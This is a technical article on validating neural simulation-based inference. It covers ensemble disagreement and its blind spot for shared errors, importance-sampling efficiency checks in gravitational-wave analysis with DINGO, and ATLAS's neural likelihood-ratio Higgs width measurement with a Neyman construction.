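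In their first experiment, they trained groups of three networks on a problem with two parameters, using training sets of 100 to 20,000 simulations. As the number of simulations n grew, the average divergence at first fell roughly as 1/n and then levelled off. The early decline follows if the random error in each estimated density shrinks as 1/√n, because the divergence depends on the square of the errors. More simulations do not reduce the remaining divergence, which comes from randomness in the training itself, such as the starting weights.

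The networks needed more simulations than the sizes of their training sets suggest. Each size is the number of parameter values in the set, and the simulator generated fresh data for each value every time a network trained on it. That is easy with a toy simulator but impractical when one run takes hours.

### A bump in flat data

The second experiment tests whether disagreement between networks reveals a wrong simulator. The simulator produces ten measurements of a constant θ, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.01. Alvey and colleagues trained five networks on 10,000 values of θ. On data like the training data, the largest divergence between posteriors was about 0.07, and the largest values all involved one odd network. They then gave the networks data with an added bump, highest in the middle of the ten points. The divergences stayed near their usual level for small bumps and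 began to rise at a bump height of about 0.013. At a height of 0.03, the posteriors were clearly further apart than on data without a bump.

Alvey and colleagues call the test highly sensitive, but no test can reliably detect a bump of 0.013, which is only 1.3 times the noise in one measurement. Even a test designed for a bump of exactly this shape would on average find an effect of 1.4 standard errors. If it allowed 5% false alarms, it would catch about 40% of such bumps. To use the divergence as a proper test, one also has to know how often data without a bump give equally large values. One could estimate this by applying the networks to a few hundred simulated data sets.

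A chi-squared test adds up the squared deviations of the data from the best-fitting flat line. Alvey and colleagues estimate that it would be about as sensitive as the ensemble here, and they recommend such tests as a first check because they need less computation. The ensemble is more useful when nobody can write down how the data should scatter around the model.

The answer is already wrong by the time the networks disagree. A bump with a height of 0.013 raises the average of the ten points by about 0.0055. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.0032, so its centre is 1.7 standard deviations too high.

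Other faults produce exactly the kind of data that the simulator would produce for a different θ, so no comparison of the data with simulations can reveal them. For example, if a badly adjusted instrument adds 0.05 to every measurement, the data are still flat and all five networks agree, but their posteriors are all about 16 standard deviations too high.

### Networks that disagreed about real galaxies

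Disagreement between networks has exposed a problem in a real analysis. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an attempt to infer the density of matter and the strength of its clumping from a large galaxy survey. The analysis summarised the survey with 3,677 numbers from a wavelet scattering transform and trained networks on 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogues. Networks that performed almost equally well on simulated catalogues gave clearly different posteriors for the real galaxies. Their estimates of the clumping were also biased on catalogues from other simulators.

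Pierre and colleagues combined two remedies. They first discarded every number whose average differed by more than one standard deviation between two related simulators, which removed just under half of them. This step accounted for most of the improvement in consistency across simulators, but the networks still disagreed about the real galaxies.

The other remedy transforms the remaining numbers before they reach the density estimator. During training, a penalty pushes the transformed real observation towards the transformed simulations. Used alone, this transformation made the networks' posteriors for the real galaxies nearly identical but did not fix the inconsistency between simulators. Checking only whether the networks agreed would have missed that inconsistency.

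The agreement is partly a product of the method, since the penalty trains the transformation to make the observation resemble the training data. If the penalty is very strong, the transformed data become almost the same for every catalogue, and all the networks return the prior, so they agree perfectly without having learned anything. Pierre and colleagues chose the weakest penalty at which disagreement dropped sharply, so low disagreement was no longer an independent check. Better evidence comes from 1,000 catalogues made with a third simulator, which was not used for training or for choosing the settings. With both remedies, the results on these catalogues were consistent with the other results.

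### Shared and individual errors

Some simple algebra shows why agreement proves so little. Let μ be the centre of the correct posterior, and write the centre that network m reports as

μₘ = μ + b + eₘ.

Here b is the error that all the networks share, and eₘ is the individual error of network m, which averages zero and has variance v. The average squared error of a network is b² + v. But the difference between two networks is

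μᵢ − μⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ,

and b has cancelled. If the posteriors are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the average pairwise divergence is v/σ², however large b is.

Suppose the individual errors are typically 0.1 standard deviations and the shared error is one standard deviation. The average divergence is then 0.01, which looks excellent, but the "95%" intervals contain the correct value only about 83% of the time. Adding networks gives a more precise estimate of the spread of the individual errors but no information about the shared error.

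Networks share errors because they share things like the simulator, the training simulations, the compression of the data and often the architecture. Varying one of these makes part of the shared error show up as disagreement between the networks. In the study of cosmic initial conditions, for example, the three kinds of estimator gave different error bars.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make the same split for the log loss, without assuming bell curves. Let L̄ be the average loss of the individual networks, L_ens the loss of their combined prediction and E the lowest possible loss. Then

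L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the networks, which is zero if they all agree. The second is the error that remains, which disagreement does not reveal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated both for language models, which output a probability distribution over the next piece of text. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the first to about 69% of its earlier value and the second to about 58%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the error as models grow, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of E.

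One way to save computation when building an ensemble is to train one network partway and then continue training several copies of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to test this, and found that copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent networks. An ensemble made this way can look much more certain without being more accurate. Rewarding the networks for disagreeing did not help much, because it made the individual networks worse.

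### Ensembles that agreed and were wrong

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which the shared error dominates. They trained an ensemble to predict a curve that changes rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and slowly on the right, where they are noisy. On the left, the networks failed to learn the true curve and made the same wrong predictions. Each network also estimated the noise in the data, and these estimates were far too high on the left because they included the prediction error. The total uncertainty therefore increased there, but a user would have attributed it to random noise and seen no reason to improve the model.

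*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks for data made up of linked points. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the errors grew, but the networks in the ensemble still agreed with each other. Averaging their predictions improved the log loss by less than 3%. On one data set, a different kind of model had much more of the uncertainty that disagreement measures and achieved a better log loss, which suggests that the ensemble should have been less certain.

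The amount of disagreement can also depend on an arbitrary setting. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with more weights than data points. Training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values, so doubling the size of the starting weights quadruples the variance between networks, even though the data and what one can learn from them stay the same. This is a good reason not to read the spread as an error bar. The dependence on starting weights is less of a problem for Alvey and colleagues' test, because it compares the same networks on the real observation and on simulated data.

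*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, including for recognising unfamiliar data, though their advantage over other methods narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that networks vary more because of randomness in training, which ensembles capture, than because of the random choice of training data. This comparison covers only differences between networks, so it leaves out the errors they all share.

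### Checking the data instead of the networks

A posterior predictive check tests for misspecification by drawing parameters from the estimated posterior, running the simulator with each, and comparing the results with the real data on a chosen feature. If the real data stand out from the simulated data, the simulator or the estimated posterior is wrong.

Whether a predictive check finds the mismatch depends on which feature it compares. In Cannon and colleagues' problem with the 100 numbers, the observed standard deviation was about 2.2, while the simulator gives about 1 for every θ, so a check of the standard deviation finds the mismatch even if the posterior is badly wrong. A check of the average finds nothing if the posterior is exact. If the network has put θ in the wrong place, this check may fail, but the user cannot tell whether the network or the simulator is to blame. For this reason,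 Schmitt and colleagues call predictive checks an indirect measure of misspecification.

The simulated data also have to come from the simulator itself. Generating them with a neural likelihood estimator would be quicker, but the check could then miss the estimator's own errors. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) shows this with a learned model of particle collisions. After a deliberate 5% distortion, the model's predictions still matched data generated from the model itself, but not data from the original simulator.

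Schmitt and colleagues propose a test that uses the summary network instead of the posterior. Many posterior estimators contain such a network, which compresses the data into a few numbers. They train it so that the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve in every direction. They then measure the distance between the summaries of the real data and those of simulated data, using the maximum mean discrepancy. Repeating the measurement on fresh simulations shows how large the distance can be by chance.

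One experiment used a problem with two unknown means, for which two summary numbers contain all the necessary information. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed wrong noise in the simulator. With four, it detected both, but the wrong noise also caused larger errors in the posterior. If the network discards a feature of the data, errors in that feature go undetected but also don't affect the posterior. Analyses with a single observation face a further difficulty, because the test generally has little power when there are few real data sets, although five were enough in a model of COVID-19 outbreaks.

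Some methods try to correct for the mismatch as well as detect it. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) explicitly models the difference between real and simulated data, and so also indicates which features do not fit. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, an overview of such methods, notes that this one needs a suitable error model and works best when the data consist of only a few numbers. Another method learns the correction from real observations whose true parameters are known, but cosmologists have no such observations. The overview also finds no established set of test problems for misspecification, so it is hard to say which detector or correction to prefer. Alvey and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of their test with the alternatives to future work.

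## Gravitational waves: checking each answer against the likelihood

Scientists who can compute the likelihood can use it to check and correct a network's posterior for the real observation. Gravitational-wave astronomers have done this since 2022.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time. Current detectors pick up the waves from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The main detectors are the two LIGO instruments in the United States and Virgo in Italy. From their recordings, astronomers infer 15 quantities for a pair of black holes, including their masses, spins, distance and position in the sky.

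The likelihood follows from an assumption about the detector noise. If the noise is Gaussian and its properties stay constant during the signal, then

log p(d | θ) = −½ Σ |d(f) − h(f, θ)|² / σ(f)² + constant,

where d(f) is the recorded data at frequency f, h(f, θ) is the wave that a physical model predicts for parameters θ, and σ(f) is the strength of the noise. Kolmus, Janquart and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning neural posterior estimation for gravitational wave inference*, put the time needed to simulate one wave at tens of milliseconds to several seconds. Standard samplers can need millions of such simulations, so they usually take hours to days per event.

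Astronomers cannot always wait that long. Merging neutron stars also emit light, which soon fades. In 2017, a sky map made from gravitational waves helped astronomers find the light from one such merger, GW170817, 11 hours after the signal. Black hole mergers usually emit no light, but the number of them makes slow analysis a problem. *BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) cites projections of about one detection per minute for next-generation observatories.

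### Weighting the network's draws

DINGO (Deep INference for Gravitational-wave Observations) is a normalizing flow trained on simulated signals in simulated noise. Given a recording and an estimate of the noise spectrum, it typically produces draws from its estimated posterior in less than a minute. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, added a second step, in which each draw θᵢ receives the weight

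wᵢ = p(d | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | d).

The numerator, likelihood times prior, is the correct posterior apart from the constant factor p(d). The denominator is the density that the network gives to the draw. Where this density is too low, draws are too rare, and larger weights make up for it. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. For any quantity g(θ), the average of w × g over many draws approaches

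∫ q(θ | d) [p(d | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | d)] g(θ) dθ = p(d) ∫ p(θ | d) g(θ) dθ.

The network's density q cancels, along with its errors. Setting g = 1 shows that the average weight is an estimate of the evidence p(d), which astronomers use to compare physical models.

A perfect network would give every draw the same weight. The more unequal the weights are, the fewer draws effectively contribute to the result. The effective number of draws and the efficiency are

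n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² and ε = n_eff / n.

Suppose five draws have weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 40, so the effective number of draws is 100/40 = 2.5 and the efficiency is 50%. The last draw has 60% of the total weight.

*Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) points out that efficiency falls much more when a posterior is too narrow than when it is too wide. For a single parameter with a Gaussian posterior, a network whose width is s times the true width has an efficiency of √(2s² − 1)/s² in the limit of many draws. An error bar 43% too long (s = 1.43) still gives 86%. For an error bar 30% too short (s = 0.7), the formula gives no real value, because rare draws in the tails have such large weights that the efficiency falls towards zero as the number of draws grows. The fall is slow, and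 the efficiency would still be around 50% after 100,000 draws.

With several independent parameters, the efficiencies multiply. If all 15 error bars are 43% too long, the efficiency is 0.86¹⁵, or about 10%. A low efficiency can therefore come from moderate errors in each parameter. Pinchbeck and colleagues regard anything above about 1% as good, since generating 100 draws for each effective one is still quick. Efficiency describes the network's original draws, so the weighted posterior can be accurate even at 1% if enough effective draws remain.

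### Forty-two mergers

Dax and colleagues applied the method to 42 black hole mergers, with 100,000 draws for each, using two models of the wave. With IMRPhenomXPHM, the median efficiency was 10.9% and an event typically took less than an hour. With the slower SEOBNRv4PHM, the median was 4.4% and an event took about ten hours. A standard sampler would have needed several months per event with the slower model, so they compared the method directly with a standard sampler on only two events, using the faster model.

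They measured the disagreement for each parameter separately with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Gravitational-wave astronomers treat two posteriors as indistinguishable if the largest divergence across parameters is at most 0.002 nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For the merger GW151012, the network's largest divergence from a standard sampler was 0.053 nat before reweighting and 0.002 nat afterwards. Bilby, a second standard program, differed from that sampler by 0.004 nat, more than the reweighted network did.

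In *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars*, Iwaya, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested a network on 1,024 simulated signals and found it well calibrated for every parameter considered. For most parameters, its posteriors also matched those from nested sampling, a standard method. But for the parameter with the worst match, the median divergence between the two posteriors was more than 0.01 bits (0.007 nat), over three times the usual tolerance.

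### What a low efficiency can mean

The weights are computed directly from the data and the wave model, so they can show when a network has gone wrong on unfamiliar data. Dax and colleagues gave DINGO a recording with a glitch (a short burst of noise from the instrument or its surroundings) but no signal, and the efficiency was about 0.001%.

They also tried to make the network give wrong answers by altering its input. Small changes to real data barely affected its output, which they attribute to the noisy training data and to a first layer built from the main patterns of clean signals. They then started from pure noise and altered it in 400 steps until the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first merger that LIGO detected. The efficiency was about 0.01% on the altered noise, compared with 1.48% for the same network on the real recording.

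A low efficiency can have several causes, and the number alone is not enough to tell them apart. For the merger GW200129, the efficiency was 0.1% with one wave model and 0.4% with the other, and it kept falling as the number of draws grew. A glitch in the Livingston data at the time may be responsible, but the orbit may also have been elongated, or have wobbled more strongly than either wave model can describe. Gupte, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters as the origin* that the data favour an elongated orbit over a circular, wobbling one by a factor of 6 to about 80,000, depending on how one subtracts the glitch.

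In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) analysed the event with every combination of detectors. The efficiency was low whenever they included Livingston, which fits the glitch explanation. A badly modelled wave could produce the same pattern if Livingston recorded it most clearly, so the other two explanations remain possible.

Some low efficiencies have more ordinary causes. DINGO did worse on mergers near the lower end of the mass range in its training data, and Dax and colleagues suggest training on a wider range. In a toy problem with connected springs, Kolmus and colleagues found that efficiency generally rose with the number of similar examples in the training data.

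### When the likelihood is wrong

Reweighting requires a computable likelihood, which many simulators do not have. An approximate likelihood is at best a partial substitute. In the study of cosmic initial conditions, for example, reweighting with the Gaussian likelihood would have turned the neural posterior into the conventional one, including any error from the Gaussian assumption.

Gravitational-wave astronomers found such an error in their own likelihood. Before an analysis, they fade the data in and out at the ends of the chosen stretch. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), the methods paper for an official catalogue of detections, disclosed that five widely used programs had corrected for this fading in the wrong place. The mistake raised the likelihood to the power

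β = 1 / (1 − 5T_w / 4T),

where T_w is the fading time at each end and T the length of the stretch. With one second of fading in a four-second stretch, β is 1.45. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to this power shortens the error bar by a factor of √1.45, or about 17%, so that with a flat prior a "95%" interval covers only 90%. This is the worst case. The next catalogue's methods paper, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), describes the actual differences as small, but the correction systematically widened the posteriors.

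Kofler and colleagues note that the 2022 DINGO study also handled this factor incorrectly. The study's results agreed closely with those of a standard sampler, but this comparison could not have exposed the mistake because both calculations contained it. Tests on simulated signals with known parameters, which work like the rank test, confirmed the error. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) shows that leaving the factor out gives unbiased posteriors for all but very loud signals.

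In another shared error, analyses of the first three observing runs in effect used the wrong sign for the average correction to the LIGO detectors' calibration. Astronomers noticed this only when they inferred Hanford's calibration from a later signal. According to *GWTC-5.0*, preliminary corrections typically changed the posteriors by no more than sampling error, although even small errors can matter when researchers combine many events.

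Efficiency can also be high when the noise model is wrong. Kofler and colleagues' network had an efficiency of 14.8% on the merger GW190701, well above its median, under the assumption of a circular orbit. When Gupte and colleagues subtracted one estimate of a glitch in the Livingston data, the evidence favoured an elongated orbit by a factor of about 4,800. When they averaged over 100 possible versions of the glitch, the factor fell to 2.6. Reweighting cannot correct for uncertainty in the glitch, because it takes the cleaned data as given.

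### When the network misses part of the posterior

The weights give no information about regions where the network never draws samples. Suppose the correct posterior has two equal humps, and the network reproduces one perfectly and misses the other. All the weights are then equal, so the efficiency is 100% even though half of the posterior is missing. The estimated evidence is half of the correct value, yet the nominal standard error of its logarithm, √((1 − ε)/(nε)), is zero.

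The training loss discourages this failure, because half of the training simulations that resemble the observation have their true parameters in the second hump. If the network gives that hump a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the KL divergence is 2.8, compared with 0.16 for an error bar 30% too short. The divergence grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Variational inference, another way of fitting a distribution, usually minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, ∫ q log(q/p) dθ. That divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, when the fit misses one hump completely.

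A small probability in the second hump can be enough to expose the problem. If the estimator gives that hump a probability of 0.001, about 100 of 100,000 draws land there, each with roughly 1,000 times the weight of a draw from the first hump. The efficiency drops to 0.4%, and the weighted posterior has both humps again. If the probability is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 draws lands there and the efficiency looks perfect.

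The loss is an average over training simulations, so it offers little protection on data unlike them. Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking, when the efficiency is low, whether the estimated evidence stabilizes as the number of draws grows. They also compared DINGO's evidence with Bilby's, which was higher by roughly one standard error on both events. The difference could have been chance or a sign that DINGO had missed something. For GW151012, they fitted a flow to a million Bilby draws and reweighted draws from that flow instead of DINGO's. This gave a log evidence of −16412.89, almost identical to DINGO's −16412.88. They acknowledge that the two calculations are not fully independent.

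### Neutron stars and sky maps

Neutron star signals last for minutes, too long for the original DINGO network. In *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2024) solved this by first making a rough estimate of the chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that determines how fast the wave's frequency rises. They used it to remove most of the signal's oscillation, which let them compress the data about a hundredfold. The new version, DINGO-BNS, infers all 17 parameters in about a second, including the reweighting, so astronomers can have a checked result before they point a telescope.

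The sky area that should contain the source with 90% probability was typically about 30% smaller with DINGO-BNS than with Bayestar, the program behind the first public alerts. Bayestar works in seconds but uses only a summary of the data. A smaller area helps only if it still contains the source 90% of the time. When DINGO-BNS analysed GW170817 using only data from before the merger, the true position lay in the tail of its distribution. This may be because a loud glitch overlapped with the signal. The reweighting would not correct for the glitch because it assumes Gaussian noise. *Pre-merger sky localization of gravitational waves from binary neutron star mergers* (2023), which compared a different network with Bayestar on 2,000 simulated mergers, also left real noise and glitches to later work.

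### Changing detectors and whole catalogues

Detector noise changes over time, so DINGO needs a good estimate of the noise spectrum for each event. For the merger GW190517, Kofler and colleagues at first used an estimate that missed excess noise at Hanford around 500 Hz, and the efficiency was 0% with every network they tried. A better estimate raised it to as much as 2.17%. In an earlier study of drifting noise, DINGO reached a median efficiency of 36.8% on 37 events, but that study used a simpler wave model and a narrower range of masses.

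The combination of working detectors and usable frequencies also varies. Kofler and colleagues trained one network, DINGO-T1, to handle 17 such combinations by randomly removing parts of its training data. Their experiments would otherwise have required 94 networks, each with fixed settings. On simulated signals, the median efficiency fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three, because more data make the posterior narrower and harder to learn.

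| Study | Real events | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Dax and colleagues, 2022 | 42 black hole mergers, two detectors | median 10.9% or 4.4%, depending on the wave model |
| Dax and colleagues, 2024 | 2 neutron star mergers | average 31.0% |
| Kofler and colleagues, fixed settings | 30 black hole mergers, three detectors | median 1.4% |
| Kofler and colleagues, DINGO-T1 | 48 black hole mergers, two or three detectors | median 4.2% |
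| Pinchbeck and colleagues | 38 black hole mergers, two detectors | median 7% |

These figures can't be used to rank the networks, because the events, detectors and wave models differ. With only the two LIGO detectors, for example, DINGO-T1 reached 11%. The median also doesn't reflect the difficult events. Pinchbeck and colleagues obtained reliable posteriors in 3 minutes to 1.5 hours for the 29 events with efficiencies above 1%, but the others took up to 35 hours.

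Very loud signals are particularly difficult because their posteriors are so narrow. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated signals for LISA, a planned detector in space. For the loudest, the efficiency was 0.05% and random fluctuations dominated the weighted posterior. One remedy is to continue training the network on the single event of interest. Kolmus and colleagues used this to raise efficiencies from nearly 0% to between 10% and 80% within ten minutes. But their method learns from the network's own weighted draws, so it cannot recover a region where the network never draws.

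Gupte and colleagues built the check into a survey of 84 mergers. They used DINGO for most of them and switched to nested sampling when DINGO produced fewer than 3,000 effective draws. Switching solves the numerical problem but doesn't correct for glitches in the data, because nested sampling uses the same likelihood, so they treated several glitches separately. The official catalogue, *GWTC-5.0*, was more cautious, relying on standard samplers for its new events and using DINGO only as a cross-check.

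Faster inference also makes it practical to test a whole analysis on simulated signals. Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, looked for departures from general relativity and found a mild offset in GW150914. They then analysed 1,000 simulated signals that obeyed the theory, and 11.5% of them showed an offset at least as large. Their method took about 38 minutes to analyse the real event, compared with 177 hours for a standard sampler. At those speeds, 1,000 analyses in a row would take about 26 days with their method and 20 years with the sampler. The simulated noise was Gaussian, so the result does not rule out a glitch as the cause of the offset.

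## The Higgs boson: building the checks into a measurement

Particle physicists cannot reweight a network's output as gravitational-wave astronomers do, because nobody can compute the likelihood of a collision as a detector records it. But they can simulate collisions in large numbers, and their data consist of many separate collisions instead of a single observation. The ATLAS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider relied on both facts to get trustworthy error bars from imperfect networks. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) describes the method, and *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) applies it to real data.

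### Why ATLAS replaced its histograms

The Higgs boson normally has a mass of 125 GeV, but quantum theory allows it to exist briefly with a much larger mass. Such a Higgs boson is called off-shell. ATLAS looked for off-shell Higgs bosons that decay into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons. The Higgs boson's width, the natural spread of its mass, is predicted to be 4.1 MeV. This is hundreds of times smaller than the detector's error in measuring the mass, so the width has to be measured indirectly. Physicists can do this by comparing the production rates of ordinary and off-shell Higgs bosons, because only the ordinary rate depends on the width. The comparison assumes that no unknown physics affects the two rates differently.

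The unknown parameter is the signal strength µ. It is 1 if the off-shell signal is as strong as the Standard Model of particle physics predicts, and 0 if there is none. Other processes also produce four electrons or muons, and some of them interfere with the signal as overlapping waves do. The expected number of collisions with measured features x is therefore

ν(µ) p(x | µ) = µ S(x) + √µ I(x) + B(x),

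where S is the signal, B the background and I the interference, which is negative overall. If the signal were 10 collisions and the interference −20, for example, µ = 0 and µ = 4 would predict the same total.

ATLAS's earlier analysis reduced each collision to a single number and counted collisions in bins. This loses information, because the number that best separates µ = 0 from µ = 1 is not the best one for separating µ = 2 from µ = 1. It also treats all collisions in a bin as identical. The new analysis describes each collision by 14 numbers and trains classifiers to distinguish each simulated process J from a fixed reference sample. As in ratio estimation, the classifier's output gives the density ratio r_J(x) = p_J(x) / p_ref(x). The formula for combining the processes is known, so the networks do not have to learn how the data depend on µ:

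p(x | µ) / p_ref(x) = (1/ν(µ)) Σ f_J(µ) ν_J r_J(x).

Here ν_J is the expected number of collisions from process J, and f_J(µ) describes how that number changes with µ. Multiplying the result over all collisions gives the likelihood ratio for the whole data set.

The table compares the two analyses of the same collisions. The expected results come from simulated data with µ = 1.

| Result | Histograms | Neural networks |
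|---|---|---|
| 68% interval for µ, observed | 0.02 to 2.00 | 0.33 to 1.62 |
| 68% interval for µ, expected | below 2.14 | 0.05 to 2.04 |
| 95% interval for µ, expected | below 3.10 | below 2.38 |
| Evidence against µ = 0, observed | 0.8 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Evidence against µ = 0, expected | 0.5 standard deviations | 1.3 standard deviations |

The observed 68% interval became 35% shorter, but part of this was luck. The expected interval shrank by only 7% at the 68% level and 23% at the 95% level. If the Standard Model is right, ATLAS would find evidence against µ = 0 at least this strong in about 11% of experiments. Combining the result with another decay channel gives evidence of 3.7 standard deviations and a width of 4.3 MeV, with a 68% interval from 2.4 to 7.0 MeV, about 14% shorter than before.

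In *Unbinning global LHC analyses*, Bahl, Plehn and Schmal (2025) also found that neural inference did better than histograms in another analysis, which combined four processes that produce pairs of bosons.

### Testing the learned ratios

In a histogram analysis, a badly trained classifier only makes the result less precise, because the counts in the bins still follow a known distribution. When the network supplies the likelihood ratio itself, its errors go directly into the result and add up over collisions. If the network overestimates the log ratio between two values of µ by 0.001 per collision, the total error after 1,000 collisions is 1. The usual test statistic is twice the log likelihood ratio, so it shifts by 2, whereas a shift of 1 is normally enough to move a value of µ from the best fit to the edge of the 68% interval.

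ATLAS's first precaution was to average many networks. It divided the simulated collisions into ten parts and trained 10 to 70 networks for each part on collisions from the other nine. This gave 100 to 700 networks per process, none of which evaluated a collision from its own training data. A wide spread between networks shows where there are too few training examples. To measure the effect on the result, ATLAS resampled the networks, repeated the fit and included the resulting scatter in µ as an extra uncertainty. This uncertainty contributed less than 0.01 to the total, but it leaves out any error that the networks share.

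ATLAS then compared the predicted class frequencies with the actual frequencies in simulated collisions. Of the collisions that the classifier gives a 0.8 probability of coming from process J, 80% should come from J and 20% from the reference sample. If only 75% come from J, the correct ratio of J to reference is 3, not the predicted 4. The predictions agreed well with the simulations both at µ = 0.3, where interference dominates, and at µ = 1.7, where the signal dominates.

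A classifier can pass this test while ignoring useful information, as happened with PIT tests for galaxy distances. Suppose 60% of the collisions from J have a high mass, compared with 20% of those in the reference sample, and the two samples are otherwise identical. A classifier that ignores the mass gives every collision a probability of 0.5 of coming from J. This is perfectly calibrated, because half of all the collisions come from J.

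A reweighting test catches this error. Multiplying the weight of each reference collision by its density ratio should make the reference sample match J. The correct ratios, 3 at high mass and 0.5 at low mass, raise the share of high-mass collisions from 20% to 60%. The classifier that ignores the mass gives a ratio of 1 everywhere, so the share stays at 20%. ATLAS compared reweighted and genuine samples on many observables, including some that were not inputs to the networks. The method paper also recommends checking that the ratio averages 1 over the reference sample. The average can be wrong if rounding errors spoil outputs very close to 0 or 1.

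Histograms of individual observables can match even if the correlations between the observables are wrong. ATLAS therefore trained a second classifier to distinguish the reweighted sample from the genuine one, and the classifier could not tell them apart. The measurement paper treats this result as limited evidence because the classifier tests only part of the range of possible collisions.

In the last of these tests, which covered the whole analysis, ATLAS simulated data sets with known values of µ and checked that the best fit recovered them. Neither paper sets a numerical tolerance for any of the tests. ATLAS mostly judged the differences against the statistical error of the simulated samples, so the size of error it could detect depended on how many collisions it had simulated. The best-fit test is the easiest to interpret because it measures the error in µ itself, which readers can compare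 with the final error bar of +0.75 and −0.54.

### The Neyman construction

The ratios are still not exact after these tests. Even with exact ratios, the interference would have made it doubtful that the test statistic followed its textbook distribution. ATLAS therefore used a method, published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1937, that does not assume this distribution.

1. Choose a value of µ and simulate many complete experiments at that value. For the distributions shown in the method paper, ATLAS used 15,000.
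2. For each experiment, compute the test statistic t(µ), which is twice the difference between the log likelihood at the best-fitting value and at µ. It is small if µ fits the data nearly as well as the best value does.
3. Find the threshold c(µ) that 68% of the simulated experiments stay below.
4. Repeat this for other values of µ.
5. Compute t(µ) for the real data. The 68% interval contains every µ for which t(µ) is below c(µ).

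The interval contains the true value whenever t at the true value is below its threshold, and step 3 ensures that this happens in 68% of experiments. This holds for every true value, so it does not depend on averaging over a prior, and it holds even if t comes from an incorrect likelihood.

Suppose an instrument measures θ with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, but the network's likelihood has a width of only 0.7. The test statistic for a measurement x is (x − θ)²/0.49. With the textbook threshold of 1, the interval is x ± 0.7 and contains the true θ only 52% of the time. In the simulated experiments, the test statistic at the true θ is below 2.04 in 68% of cases, and using 2.04 as the threshold gives the correct interval of x ± 1.

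Other errors make the interval longer. If the network's best estimate is always one standard deviation too high, the construction gives an interval that extends 1.49 standard deviations either side of that estimate. This interval is 49% longer than necessary and still centred too high, but it covers the truth 68% of the time. An imperfect network therefore reduces precision but not coverage, provided that the simulated experiments resemble real ones.

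ATLAS's simulated experiments depend partly on the networks, which weakens this guarantee. Some of its simulation programs give collisions negative weights, which cannot be used as probabilities for drawing collisions, so ATLAS drew them from the reference sample with probabilities adjusted by the learned density ratios. An error in those ratios can affect both the test statistic and its threshold. In the example above, if the simulated experiments also had a width of 0.7, the threshold would be 1 again and the real coverage 52%. The reweighting test is therefore important for coverage as well as precision. The method paper suggests training separate ensembles for drawing the experiments.

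In the measurement, the thresholds for rejecting µ = 0 at one and two standard deviations were 1.99 and 5.18, almost the same as the 1.97 and 5.19 from the large-sample approximation. This agreement is weak evidence that the networks are accurate, because if the same ratios are used to generate and analyse the simulated experiments, the two sets of thresholds should nearly agree even when the ratios are wrong.

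### Allowing for errors in the simulator

The simulator has known weaknesses, such as uncertain energy measurements and theoretical calculations that leave out small terms. ATLAS represented each weakness by a nuisance parameter α, an extra unknown that is not of interest in itself, and used 127 of these parameters in total.

For each nuisance parameter that changes the shape of the data, ATLAS ran the simulation at the standard setting and with the parameter shifted up and down by one standard deviation. It trained more networks to estimate how each shift changes the density of every collision, and used a smooth function to interpolate between the settings. It then multiplied the effects of different parameters, which assumes that they are independent. *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (2026) similarly trains one network for each source of uncertainty and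 checks the networks with classifier tests.

The fit can adjust the nuisance parameters, but moving α by one standard deviation from its independently measured value adds 1 to −2 log L, where L is the likelihood, and moving it by two adds 4. For each µ, the fit uses the nuisance parameter values that minimise the total −2 log L. It therefore rejects a value of µ only if no plausible set of simulator errors can reconcile it with the data.

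In the four-lepton measurement, these uncertainties contributed +0.17 and −0.14 to the error in µ, compared with +0.73 and −0.50 from the limited number of collisions. Jets, the sprays of particles that accompany some collisions, were the largest experimental source, at about 0.1.

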